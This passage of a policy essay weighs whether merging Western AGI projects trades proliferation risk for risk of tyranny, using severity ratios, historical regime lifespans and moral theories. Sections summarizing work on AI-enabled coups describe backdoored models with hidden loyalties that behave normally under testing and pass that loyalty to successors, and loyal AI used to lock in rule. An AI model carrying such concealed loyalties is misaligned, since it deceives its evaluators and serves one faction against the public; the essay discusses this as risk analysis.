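Hadshar and Davidson, in their Forethought paper on a single Western AGI project, argue that merging the existing projects would concentrate power in several ways. The merged project would have more resources than any one firm has now and would lack the competitors that constrain each firm. Rival laboratories have the expertise to notice when a developer is doing something wrong and a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes each firm to show that its AI serves the wider public and not just its developer.

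People outside the project would have weaker AI because a monopoly can keep its best systems to itself. A company with competitors has to sell its best systems quickly and cheaply or lose business. Hadshar and Davidson are considering future systems that would greatly extend what people can do, so people without them would have much less power.

The merged project would also be closer to the government. Hadshar and Davidson expect the US government to work closely with AGI developers however many there are, but the government and the president have limited attention, so they could be more deeply involved in one project than in five. The project would gain access to state resources beyond AI, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

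*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use such advantages to seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the state running. If AI can do that work, the group needs far fewer people to cooperate. Those seizing power might be the leaders of an AI company, military officers, or a lawful head of state who wants to escape the limits of the office.

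*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three mechanisms. The first is open loyalty, in which a leader can openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey that leader. The second is hidden loyalty, in which someone with enough control over a model's training makes it serve their interests while it behaves normally in tests. Governments and armies would then adopt the model for ordinary reasons, and it would later act for that person. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. The third is exclusive access, in which a few people have AI for planning, hacking or weapons design that nobody else can match.

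Centralization makes exclusive access easier, because no competitor has similar systems and the project doesn't need to sell its own. It probably makes hidden loyalties easier too, because, as Hadshar and Davidson point out, fewer independent experts would be able to find them. The effect on open loyalty is less clear. A president who wants an obedient robot army can ask competing suppliers in turn until one agrees, but would have no other supplier if a single project refused. Whether it would refuse depends on how independent it is of the president, and Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be less independent than several.

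Having more projects can also raise the chance of tyranny, because more groups might attempt a seizure, just as having more holders means more people might cause a catastrophe. Suppose five independent firms each have a 2.1% chance of seizing control. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.979^5, or about 10%, as in the table. For centralization to raise this to 20%, the single project has to be nearly ten times as likely to seize control as any one of the firms. If it were only about five times as likely, centralizing would not make a seizure more likely.

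A factor of ten is a strong assumption, but there is some reason to believe it. Each of the five firms faces four others with comparable AI, while the single project faces none and may have a government behind it. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralization is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power, but they are very uncertain and have not modelled how the risks compare. Much of their uncertainty is about how well someone could design a central project, since checks on it could make a seizure of power less likely.

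### Surviving early resistance

A group that seizes a capital still has to gain control of the country. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the troops did not storm the parliament building where their opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. Weapons controlled by loyal AI might not hesitate or change sides as human soldiers can, which would help a usurper with or without centralization.

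Centralization matters at this step mainly because it affects what AI the usurper's opponents have. Under distributed development, the rest of the government, foreign states and rival companies would have AI not much worse than the usurper's, and they could use it to defend their networks and coordinate a response. Under centralization, they would have only what the project had chosen to release.

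The size of the gap depends on how long a lead lasts. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a group with exclusive access today would have to finish its seizure quickly or find a way to extend its lead. Hadshar and Davidson take the second possibility seriously, because a project that automates AI research could use its systems to build better ones, speeding up the research again, until it could overpower everyone else. The short lag therefore makes centralization both a weak defence against terrorists and less useful to a tyrant. Someone who doubts that exclusion can last should lower both the six-point benefit and the four-point harm.

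Ordinary technology helps both sides as well. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, that AI could automate detailed monitoring of everything people do in public, online and offline. He adds that the internet and encrypted messages have given rebels new tools. He thinks the balance might hold, or even shift towards freedom, but he sees a credible chance that it will shift towards control.

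Ilya Somin, in a post about the dangers of world government on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that no totalitarian movement has ever taken power in an advanced, long-established democracy. Such movements have taken over fairly free societies in crisis, as in Germany, Italy and Russia. But Somin also points out that even a very low risk builds up over decades. For example, a 0.2% chance each year becomes an 18% chance over a century.

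This record may not apply well to AI. The movements Somin describes needed a mass following, and old democracies have institutions and habits that make one hard to build. A group with a loyal AI workforce might not need a following. But judges, legislators and generals in an old democracy would still recognize an unlawful order, and many would probably resist it. The record therefore seems to be better evidence about the second step of the chain than about the first.

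### Why past tyrannies ended

The best-known argument about the third step comes from the economist Caplan (2008) in *The totalitarian threat*. He uses "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake their subjects as well as rule them. The main examples did not last. In draft passages published in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), he writes that Hitler's Reich fell to its enemies in less than thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China under Deng Xiaoping let people resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. He thinks that if later rulers could learn to avoid the same failures, totalitarianism would be among the most important global risks to prevent.

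His answer begins with succession. Every ruler dies, so a regime lasts only if the next leaders believe in it as firmly as the founders did. Those leaders have to know about the outside world, because a state that ignores what freer countries are doing will fall dangerously behind them. But when they see that people elsewhere are richer and freer, they start to doubt their own system. 80,000 Hours gives Khrushchev's retreat from Stalin's methods as an example of a successor who loosened control. A totalitarian state with free rivals can therefore keep its future leaders ignorant and grow weak, or inform them and risk losing their loyalty.

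Both halves of this dilemma depend on conditions that could change. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no freer country to learn from or fall behind, and no foreign army to invade it. Technology could remove the other limit. 80,000 Hours cites several possibilities from Caplan, including longer lives for rulers, closer surveillance, and ways to engineer people's behaviour. It adds lie detection, which could help a regime promote only true believers. In Econlib's extracts, Caplan sums up the technological danger as anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the political danger as movement towards world government.

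Somin makes nearly the same argument on The Volokh Conspiracy, where he writes that relatively free rivals have historically been the greatest threat to a totalitarian regime's survival. He adds that people could not emigrate from a world government. Even if a world government existed, he puts the chance of global totalitarianism within the next century or two at "far less than 50%". The overview *Stable totalitarianism* gives a slightly different list of what has typically brought such states down: war, resistance and failed succession. If resistance belongs on the list, a regime without foreign rivals or succession problems could still be overthrown by its own subjects.

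Caplan also estimated the danger, and repeated his estimate in a later post on Econlib. He gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admits that this involves guesswork. Spread evenly over ten centuries, 5% is about 0.5% per century. The figures in the base case are higher, but they cover more than a world government that lasts a millennium. They also include a tyranny that rules only one country, so long as its rivals can no longer end it.

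80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower than Caplan's 5%. But it describes his estimate as being about "perpetual" totalitarianism, and objects that most long-lasting regimes would not be truly perpetual. Caplan's 5% also covers a totalitarian world government that fell after 1,200 years, so part of the disagreement is about what the estimate refers to.

Caplan's argument would not fully apply to a central AI project that merged only the American laboratories, because the merger would not create a world government. China would still have its own AI and army, and the project's rulers would have to watch dozens of freer countries and avoid falling behind them. The outside limit on tyranny disappears only if the project gains a large enough lead to dominate other states, or if governments centralize AI through a worldwide agreement enforced by a single body. An agent who expects neither should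 think that centralization does little to make tyranny last. If the third step stayed at 50% under centralization, the risk of tyranny would be 5% instead of 6%, and the break-even ratio would be 2.

The third step also requires the rule to be abusive, which does not follow from its being secure. According to *The totalitarian threat*, twentieth-century totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians but needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. Its main purpose was to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler whom AI had made perfectly safe would therefore have less need for terror but might still want to remake everyone. The ruler might also be fairly benign. Nobody has good evidence on how likely that is, although a willingness to seize power unlawfully is a bad sign.

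### How long autocracies have lasted

Caplan's examples are few and extreme, but political scientists have also studied ordinary autocracies. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, found that military regimes since 1945 had lasted about nine years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. This order fits Caplan's emphasis on succession, since parties have procedures for replacing their leaders that strongmen often lack.

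These regimes were far from permanent. A regime that lasts 23 years on average has about a 4.3% chance of ending in any given year, assuming that chance is constant. It has a 1.3% chance of lasting a century and practically no chance of lasting a thousand years. For even odds of lasting a thousand years, its chance of ending would have to be about 0.07% a year, some sixty times lower.

A regime can be permanent only if almost every cause of collapse is removed, including those that have seldom mattered before. Suppose that succession and foreign rivals account for three-quarters of a regime's yearly risk of collapse, and that AI and world government remove both. The remaining risk is 1.1% a year, so the regime would last about 90 years on average, and its chance of reaching a thousand years would be about one in 50,000.

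Assuming a constant yearly risk probably overstates the danger to regimes that survive. Fragile regimes fall early, and those that remain may be sturdier than average. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice and has outlived the Soviet Union, which helped to create it, by more than three decades. It also has much richer and freer neighbours, which Caplan expects to undermine a regime. It seems to have survived by keeping most of its people ignorant of the outside world and accepting the resulting poverty.

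The averages can also make autocracy look more temporary than it is. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, and finds that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. A series of dictators who overthrow each other might not seem very different from permanent tyranny to their subjects, but it doesn't meet the definition used here, because rivals keep ending each dictator's rule.

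### Whether AI breaks the pattern

None of these regimes had AI that could do the work of their officials, soldiers and spies. The idea that such AI could freeze a society's values or rulers in place is usually called lock-in. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, and he listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it, though he could link to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

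Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) later made the argument at length in *AGI and Lock-In*. They argue that human institutions drift because people forget, reinterpret and die, but a computer can store a detailed record of someone's goals, or an AI system that has those goals, and correct errors by comparing many copies. AI systems that run the institution do not age, and the institution can check each new one against the stored original, so it never has to trust a successor who grew up differently. If the institution also controls most of the world's economic and military power, no outsider can overthrow it, and loyal AI can watch for revolts. They conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

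This would remove both of Caplan's limits, as well as the small drifts that would otherwise end a regime over centuries. But the argument covers only what would be technically possible, not how likely anyone is to do it. It also depends on conditions that a usurper might not meet. The AI has to be reliably loyal, and if the ruler's engineers have made a mistake, the regime could lose control to its own machines. The institution has to dominate all or nearly all of the world. And the founders have to agree on what to lock in. Twelve conspirators may find that harder than seizing power, since each has reason to fear what the others will lock in.

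In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, a discussion of the book within George Orwell's *1984*, a reader named Henri Hein found the efficient Thought Police one of the novel's less plausible features, reasoning that governments are inefficient at everything else. AI weakens this objection, because software that reads every message doesn't get bored or take bribes. But someone still has to decide what the software should look for, and a ruler who gets information only from obedient machines may make very large mistakes.

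The average lifespan of regimes without AI is weak evidence of how long regimes with AI would last. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI makes lock-in possible and a usurper uses it. Otherwise, AI changes nothing and the regime lasts 23 years on average. The chance that the regime lasts a thousand years is then almost exactly 50%. Averaging the yearly risks of collapse in the two cases would instead give about 2.2%, which wrongly implies that the regime has almost no chance of lasting that long. The result depends almost entirely on the probability of lock-in, and more data on past dictatorships would hardly change the estimate of that probability.

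This makes the 50% and 60% in the table look high. They imply that a small group that took power and survived the first resistance would be at least as likely as not to lock in abusive rule. A reader who finds the feasibility argument interesting but unproven might prefer a third of those figures under both policies. The risk of tyranny would then be 0.7% under distributed development and 2% under centralization, a rise of about 1.3 points. The break-even ratio would be 4.5, so both agents would centralize.

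Doubts about lock-in thus favour centralization, but less than this calculation suggests. The tyrannies removed from the last row would still be dictatorships that last for decades, and assigning them a substantial loss would restore part of the case against centralizing.

### Concentration without centralization

The four-point rise also depends on the assumption that distributed development stays distributed. Power might concentrate anyway if one company pulls far ahead of the rest or a government gains control over several companies without merging them.

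American policy in 2026 moved some way towards government control of this kind. In June the White House issued an order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it also had a say over who could use GPT-5.6 Sol, while the companies were still competing to build stronger models. Hadshar and Davidson's worry about closeness to government therefore also applies to several competing projects, though perhaps less strongly than to a single one.

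These events show that a government can decide who uses AI, at least for a while, and that companies will comply. They are much weaker evidence about tyranny, because nothing in the public accounts suggests that officials kept a capability for their exclusive use or that anyone gave a model hidden loyalties. The warning about Fable 5's safeguards even supports having several companies, since it came from Amazon, which has its own AI business. The warning concerned a security flaw, not a plot, but finding the flaw took the kind of outside expertise that Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to lack.

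Hadshar and Davidson answer three arguments that concentration is inevitable. The first is that training costs will rise until only one project can afford them. They reply that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. The second is that the leading project will automate its research and leave everyone else behind. They take this danger very seriously but think governments could prevent it with outside oversight, or by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Governments might also make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. The third is that governments will step in for national security. They reply that governments often get what they need through contracts with private firms.

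If these replies only partly succeed, distributed development could still end with one dominant project. Suppose the chance of that is 50%, and that the risk of tyranny is 6% if it happens, the same as under centralization, and 2% if it doesn't. The overall risk of tyranny under distributed development is then 4%, so centralizing raises it by only two percentage points. If nothing else changed, the break-even ratio would double to 3 and both agents would centralize.

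But a dominant project might also keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, just as deliberate centralization would. The chance of a proliferation catastrophe under distributed development would then be 4% half the time and 10% the other half, or 7% overall. Centralizing would lower it by three points instead of six. The break-even ratio would be 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5 again, and the two agents would disagree as before. Unplanned concentration strengthens the case for centralizing only if it brings the danger of tyranny without protecting against proliferation. This could happen if one company gained overwhelming power while older open-weight models that were still dangerous in a terrorist's hands kept circulating.

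An unplanned monopoly could also be more dangerous than a planned one, because nobody would have designed limits on it in advance. If a single company again had a 50% chance of winning the race, and its win carried a 10% chance of tyranny, the overall risk of tyranny under distributed development would be 6%. Centralizing would then not increase that risk, so even someone who thought tyranny a hundred times worse than a catastrophe would have no reason to oppose centralization on those grounds.

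## How severity weights reverse the choice

The two agents in the base case have severity ratios of 1 and 2, but nothing so far explains why anyone would hold either number. A severity ratio depends on a moral view and on facts about how many people a catastrophe kills, whether the survivors can rebuild, what life under the tyrant is like, and how long the tyranny lasts. If the base-case probabilities stay fixed, the break-even ratio remains 1.5, while familiar moral views produce severity ratios from 0.5 to 25.

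### Counting all existential catastrophes alike

Nick Bostrom calls a risk existential if it threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) recount in *Beyond Existential Risk* that he first argued that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for risk-neutral utilitarians who want the greatest total welfare. He later offered a rule of thumb, Maxipok, for anyone acting out of impersonal concern: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

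If every proliferation catastrophe and every permanent tyranny is existential, the chance of an OK outcome is 88% under distributed development and 90% under centralization, so an agent who follows Bostrom's rule should centralize. The rule gives both disasters the same weight, a severity ratio of 1.

There is a case for putting permanent tyranny in the same class as extinction. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures, which could be a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilization survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". If the future could otherwise have vast value, a future worth nothing and one worth a few per cent of that value are both nearly total losses, so treating them as equal makes little difference.

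### When most catastrophes are recoverable

It is much harder to believe that every proliferation catastrophe is existential. A terrorist group with a engineered pathogen might kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave survivors who rebuild. Suppose that only one such catastrophe in ten is unrecoverable, that permanent tyranny always is, and that an agent counts only permanent loss. Set the loss of humanity's future at 1. The average catastrophe costs 0.1, a tyranny costs 1, and the severity ratio is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. The expected losses are:

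- Distributed development: 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.03
- Centralization: 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.064

This agent should reject centralization, which more than doubles the chance of permanent loss. The agent is still following Bostrom's rule, and only an assumption about recovery has changed. The chance of an OK outcome is now 97% under distributed development and 93.6% under centralization.

If a share *s* of catastrophes is unrecoverable, the ratio is 1 ÷ *s*, which is below 1.5 only when *s* is above two-thirds. Someone who applies Bostrom's rule to the base case should therefore centralize only if they believe more than two-thirds of proliferation catastrophes would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, which is a strong belief about attacks by individuals and small groups.

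Counting only permanent loss also has the harsh consequence that killing billions gets no weight if the survivors eventually rebuild. An agent can give recoverable catastrophes considerable weight without changing its choice. If a recoverable catastrophe is half as bad as losing the whole future, the average catastrophe has a severity of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the ratio is 1.8, still above break-even. This agent would become indifferent only if recoverable catastrophes were about 63% as bad as losing the whole future.

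### Futures between the best and the worthless

MacAskill and Assadi criticize Bostrom's rule on different grounds, arguing that it is a good guide only if nearly all possible futures are either excellent or close to worthless, a condition they call Dichotomy. If many futures lie in between, an action can make the future much better or worse without changing the chance of an existential catastrophe, and the rule ignores that effect.

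Their main example resembles the choice between centralized and distributed AI. Small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. A world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. The expected value of the future is therefore 95% of its potential with the world government and 99% without it, but an agent who follows Bostrom's rule would still choose the world government.

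The break-even formula gives the same result. The world government lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point and raises the chance of the authoritarian loss by 100 points, from zero to certainty, so the break-even severity ratio is 0.01. The authoritarian loss is 5% as bad as extinction, a severity ratio of 0.05, which is five times the break-even value. The world government is the worse choice, even though the authoritarian loss is much milder than extinction, because it makes that loss certain.

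MacAskill and Assadi divide an action's effect into existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. In the base case, centralizing raises the chance of avoiding both disasters from 88% to 90%. For an agent who counts both as total losses, that gain disappears if centralizing also makes the "neither" future more than 2.2% worse, because 0.90 × 0.978 is about 0.88. The "neither" future can include lasting, non-abusive rule by a small group or a duller or less free society, and it would not take much of either to make that future 2.2% worse.

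One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilization will eventually work out what is best and pursue it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it so as not to have a change of heart. Another defence is that all other uses of resources are worth almost nothing compared with the best ones. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about that, but point out that even if it is true, groups with different values might divide the resources, and the future could then have any fraction of its possible value.

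A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post presenting the same case, replies that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. Such lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, and Bostrom's rule would cover them. The commenter accepts some exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilization that does good things with its half and one that does not. This reply seems reasonable for permanent tyranny, which is abusive by definition, but it applies less well to the milder losses that centralization might bring with much higher probability.

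### People now alive

Bostrom and his critics both give enormous weight to future generations. An agent who cares mainly about people alive today lacks that reason to treat permanence as important, because those people will be dead within a century under either policy.

Suppose for illustration that the average person has 40 years left to live and that a catastrophe kills half of humanity. Averaged over everyone, it costs 20 years of life per person. A tyranny that removed a quarter of the value from each remaining year would cost 10 years per person, which gives a severity ratio of 0.5. The expected losses, in years per person, are:

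- Distributed development: 0.10 × 20 + 0.02 × 10 = 2.2
- Centralization: 0.04 × 20 + 0.06 × 10 = 1.4

This agent should centralize. The ratio would reach break-even only if the tyranny removed three-quarters of the value of each year, a loss of 30 years per person. Anyone who thinks most people could live well under concentrated power would put the ratio even lower.

People who care only about the living can still disagree about how much oppression reduces the value of a life. Someone who would rather die than live under a tyrant judges that such a life has negative value. On that judgement, the tyranny is as bad as losing more than 40 years of life per person, the ratio is above 2, and the agent should reject centralization.

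### Experiments on how people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested which of these views is closer to what ordinary people think, though they asked about extinction, not tyranny. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, they adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit expected most people to pick the first difference, but he thought the second was greater because only extinction removes the whole future.

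Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question and later repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they judged the step from 80% to 100% to be the greater one.

| Version of the question | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
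| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors go on to a very long, very happy future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterilization versions were meant to make participants focus less on people dying. Both raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad in Britain, but in the United States the effect of the sterilization version fell just short of statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly attend to immediate death and suffering and neglect the long term unless something reminds them of it. In a separate group of 71 people who had made existential risk their main cause, 86% of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad under the plain wording, without such a reminder.

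If extinction has a loss of 1, a person who considers the first 80% of deaths a greater loss than the remaining 20% must give an 80% catastrophe a loss above 0.5. If that person also thought permanent tyranny was as bad as extinction, their severity ratio for tyranny against the 80% catastrophe would be below 2. A person who finds extinction uniquely bad would have a ratio above 2 and should reject centralization in the base case. About 77% of the British participants who saw the plain wording would therefore have a ratio below 2, while about 77% of those who read about the happy future would have a ratio above 2. These figures depend heavily on the premise that tyranny is as bad as extinction, which the experiment did not test.

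The participants may still have had settled values, because the description of a happy future gave them a new fact about what extinction would destroy. Schubert and colleagues surveyed 183 Americans and found that people expected the future to be about as good as the present, and that those who expected a better one judged extinction to be worse. Two people with the same values could therefore disagree about the severity of extinction because one expects a better future.

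### Whether tyranny is worse than extinction

The comparison is simplest when the proliferation catastrophe kills everyone. If a flourishing future has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0, and a future under permanent tyranny has a value of *v*, then the loss from extinction is 1 and the loss from tyranny is 1 − *v*. The severity ratio, which is the loss from tyranny divided by the loss from extinction, is also 1 − *v*. It reaches the break-even ratio of 1.5 when *v* is −0.5.

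An agent who accepts the base-case probabilities should centralize if the tyranny is better than extinction (a ratio below 1), exactly as bad (a ratio of 1), or even somewhat worse. The agent should reject centralization only if the tyranny is worse than extinction by more than half the difference in value between extinction and a flourishing future.

Ord's phrase "little or no value" implies that *v* is near zero, which would favour centralization, but his category is broad. According to the EA Forum's page on dystopia, he distinguishes dystopias that nobody living in them wants, ones that only some people want and enforce on the rest, and ones that most people want. Permanent tyranny is usually the enforced kind, as in Orwell's *1984*, and that kind seems the most likely of the three to involve deliberate cruelty.

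How likely that is depends on who seizes power. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares a world ruled by a person or small group with one ruled by AI systems, and leans towards thinking human rule would be worse. People vary enormously in how kind they are, and those willing to take over the world are more likely than most to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness). They might also act from sadism or a desire for revenge, which Davidson thinks less likely in an AI. But he allows that a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have less to gain from mistreating anyone.

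Davidson presents this as a rough research note, and others disagree. A commenter on the note's LessWrong version recalls that people on the forum had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Both are comparing human takeover with AI takeover, which might leave people alive, so neither compares tyranny with extinction. The argument about who seizes power matters here mainly as a reason to think the very worst regimes are more likely.

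A small chance of a tyranny worse than extinction could be enough to decide against centralizing. Suppose that nine permanent tyrannies in ten have a value of 0.1, which is bleak but better than extinction. If the tenth has a value of −5.9, the average is 0.1 × 0.9 − 5.9 × 0.1 = −0.5, which is the break-even point. An agent could therefore think that most permanent tyrannies are better than extinction and still refuse to centralize, because one in ten is six times as bad as a flourishing future is good.

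MacAskill and Assadi give some support to the idea that the bad end of the scale extends further than the good end. Making a wonderful society ten times larger seems to make it far less than ten times better, but making a hell ten times larger does seem to make it many times worse. They raise this as a problem for the view that value has an upper limit. If the good has a limit that an ordinary pleasant civilization nearly reaches, and the bad has no limit, even a tiny chance of a galaxy-sized hell makes human survival bad in expectation. Few people would accept that conclusion, so an agent who relies on a rare and extreme tyranny to reject centralization should check whether the same numbers also make survival bad in expectation.

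Whether the tyranny is worse than extinction matters little if the catastrophe is usually recoverable. When the catastrophe destroys only 0.1 of the future's value on average, as in the earlier example, the severity ratio is (1 − *v*) ÷ 0.1, which reaches 1.5 at *v* = 0.85. An agent who counts only permanent loss should then reject centralization if the tyranny would take more than 15% of the future's value.

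### Duration and discounting

The arithmetic so far has treated a tyranny as either permanent or harmless to the long-run future. An example in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) shows why that is too crude. A totalitarian regime controls the Earth and prevents any rebellion for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Most of the damage was done when the regime took over. In a variant, humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. Bostrom's definition doesn't clearly settle whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe, because the loss may turn out not to be permanent.

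Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. By this definition, entering the regime is one existential catastrophe, and later losing the remaining hope of escape would be another. The severity of a tyranny then depends on how likely it is to end, and when.

A simple formula captures this. Suppose a tyranny destroys half the value of each year it lasts. It has a constant chance *h* of ending in any year, whether through a natural disaster, a split among its rulers or an escape that everyone had thought impossible. The agent also discounts later years at a rate *d*, so that harm in a given year counts for slightly less than the same harm a year earlier. The chance that the regime still exists after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and the weight on that year is e^(−*dt*). Adding up 0.5 × e^(−(*h* + *d*)*t*)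 over all future time gives:

loss from tyranny = 0.5 ÷ (*h* + *d*) years of value

With *h* at 0.1% a year, the regime lasts a thousand years on average. Without discounting, the loss is 0.5 ÷ 0.001, or 500 years of value. At a discount rate of 2%, it is 0.5 ÷ 0.021, or 23.8 years. The next table compares these losses with a catastrophe that destroys 20 years of value, the same loss as in the catastrophe that killed half of humanity.

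| Chance of ending each year | Discount rate | Years of value lost to tyranny | Severity ratio | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 500 | 25 | Do not centralize |
| 0.1% | 1% | 45.5 | 2.3 | Do not centralize |
| 0.1% | 2% | 23.8 | 1.19 | Centralize |
| 2.1% | 0% | 23.8 | 1.19 | Centralize |

The first and third rows use the same probabilities and the same beliefs about what each disaster would do, so discounting alone reverses the choice. The two options break even when *h* and *d* add up to 1.67%, because the tyranny then destroys 30 years of value, one and a half times as much as the catastrophe.

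The reversal depends on when the catastrophe's losses occur. The table counts all 20 years of lost value at the moment people die, so discounting does not reduce them. If the catastrophe instead halved the world's value for 40 years while survivors rebuilt, a 2% discount rate would reduce the loss from 20 years to 13.8. The severity ratio would then be 1.73, and the agent would reject centralization. At the same discount rate, the loss from extinction would be 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years of value, and the ratio would fall to 0.48.

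The last two rows of the table have the same loss for different reasons. The yearly chance of collapse, *h*, is a fact about regimes. *d*, as used here, is a pure time preference, which means caring less about suffering merely because it comes later. This is a value, so no study of dictatorships could show it to be mistaken. Suppose new evidence convinces everyone that AI could keep a regime in power for a thousand years. Someone who does not discount and had expected a 2.1% chance of collapse each year would lower that to 0.1%, and their severity ratio would rise from 1.19 to 25. Someone with a 2% time preference who had already expected 0.1% would keep the same estimate, and their ratio would stay at 1.19.

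Discount rates in economics often mix these things. An economist may discount future money because people will be richer and need it less, or because the world might end before the benefit arrives. The chance that the world ends is a fact and belongs with *h*, since there would then be no later years of tyranny. Extra wealth is a poor reason to discount the suffering of people under a tyrant, who may not get any of it. An agent who takes a 2% rate from a cost-benefit manual without separating its parts may therefore give people living under tyranny in the next century less weight than the agent intended.

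### Whether such ratios are too speculative to use

A reader may reasonably distrust a method in which changing the discount rate by one percentage point can reverse the choice about whether to centralize AI. Critics of longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter most, make this objection in general terms. According to a forum summary, *More Everything Forever* argues that longtermist arithmetic is unreliable because slightly different assumptions lead to vastly different policies. *Democratising Risk* argues that abstract definitions in the study of existential risk often conceal moral assumptions that may not represent what most people want.

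The usual reply is that nobody can avoid having a ratio, even by refusing to write one down. An official who accepts the base-case probabilities and centralizes acts as if tyranny were less than 1.5 times as bad as catastrophe, and one who declines to centralize acts as if it were more. The official also doesn't need a precise ratio. Ratios of 10 and 4 both favor not centralizing, so an official who counts only permanent loss need not know whether one catastrophe in ten or one in four is unrecoverable.

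This is a good reply, but a choice implies a range for the ratio only if the chooser accepts the probabilities and minimizes expected loss. Plausible changes to the base case have already moved the break-even ratio from 0.2 to 4.5, so the choice alone reveals little about someone with different estimates. Some people would also refuse to help build the machinery of a tyranny whatever the numbers were, because they think doing so is wrong in itself, and no severity ratio describes their view.

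Some evidence also suggests that people do not form priorities this way. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30%, while the median estimate of its actual likelihood was 5%. In a later experiment with 1,000 people, they first asked half the participants the same question about a risk to a city of one million. This made the much larger stakes of extinction more apparent, and the median threshold for extinction in this group was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. But this group did not give extinction significantly higher priority relative to healthcare, education and other issues than the control group did.

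Coleman and colleagues also taught people to multiply probability by severity, in a 10- to 15-minute session with practice problems. This training did not change participants' priorities either. They may already have been reasoning roughly this way, or they may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction. Their priorities may also have been fixed, in which case a ratio inferred from someone's policy choice would describe the choice but not explain it.

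Some speculative parts of a severity ratio are empirical and others are moral, so people can argue about them separately. *Democratising Risk* recommends keeping the study of catastrophe apart from the ethics of extinction, and using democratic deliberation as one way to deal with moral uncertainty. For the choice about centralization, researchers could estimate how often societies would recover from a catastrophe and how quickly a tyranny would end, but they have no special authority over how much a death today should count against a year of oppression three centuries from now.

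## How attitudes to risk reverse the choice when severities are agreed

Two agents may agree on the base-case probabilities, and on the effects and severity of a proliferation catastrophe and a permanent tyranny, but still disagree about centralization. This can happen when their attitudes to risk differ, meaning that one gives bad outcomes more weight than probability times severity would.

In the base case, the two main theories of risk aversion change the choice only if tyranny is worse than a catastrophe but less than 1.5 times as bad. If tyranny is less bad than a catastrophe, centralization lowers both the chance of the worse disaster and the chance of any disaster, so even a very cautious agent has no reason to object. If tyranny is more than 1.5 times as bad, an agent who minimizes expected loss already rejects centralization, and risk aversion strengthens the case against it because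 it triples the chance of the worst outcome.

### Curved utility

Economists usually represent risk aversion by assuming that the more of a good someone has, the less they value an additional unit. Their utility curve, which plots how much they value each amount, therefore flattens as the amount grows. Such a person refuses a coin flip to win or lose $1,000 because losing the money would hurt more than winning it would help.

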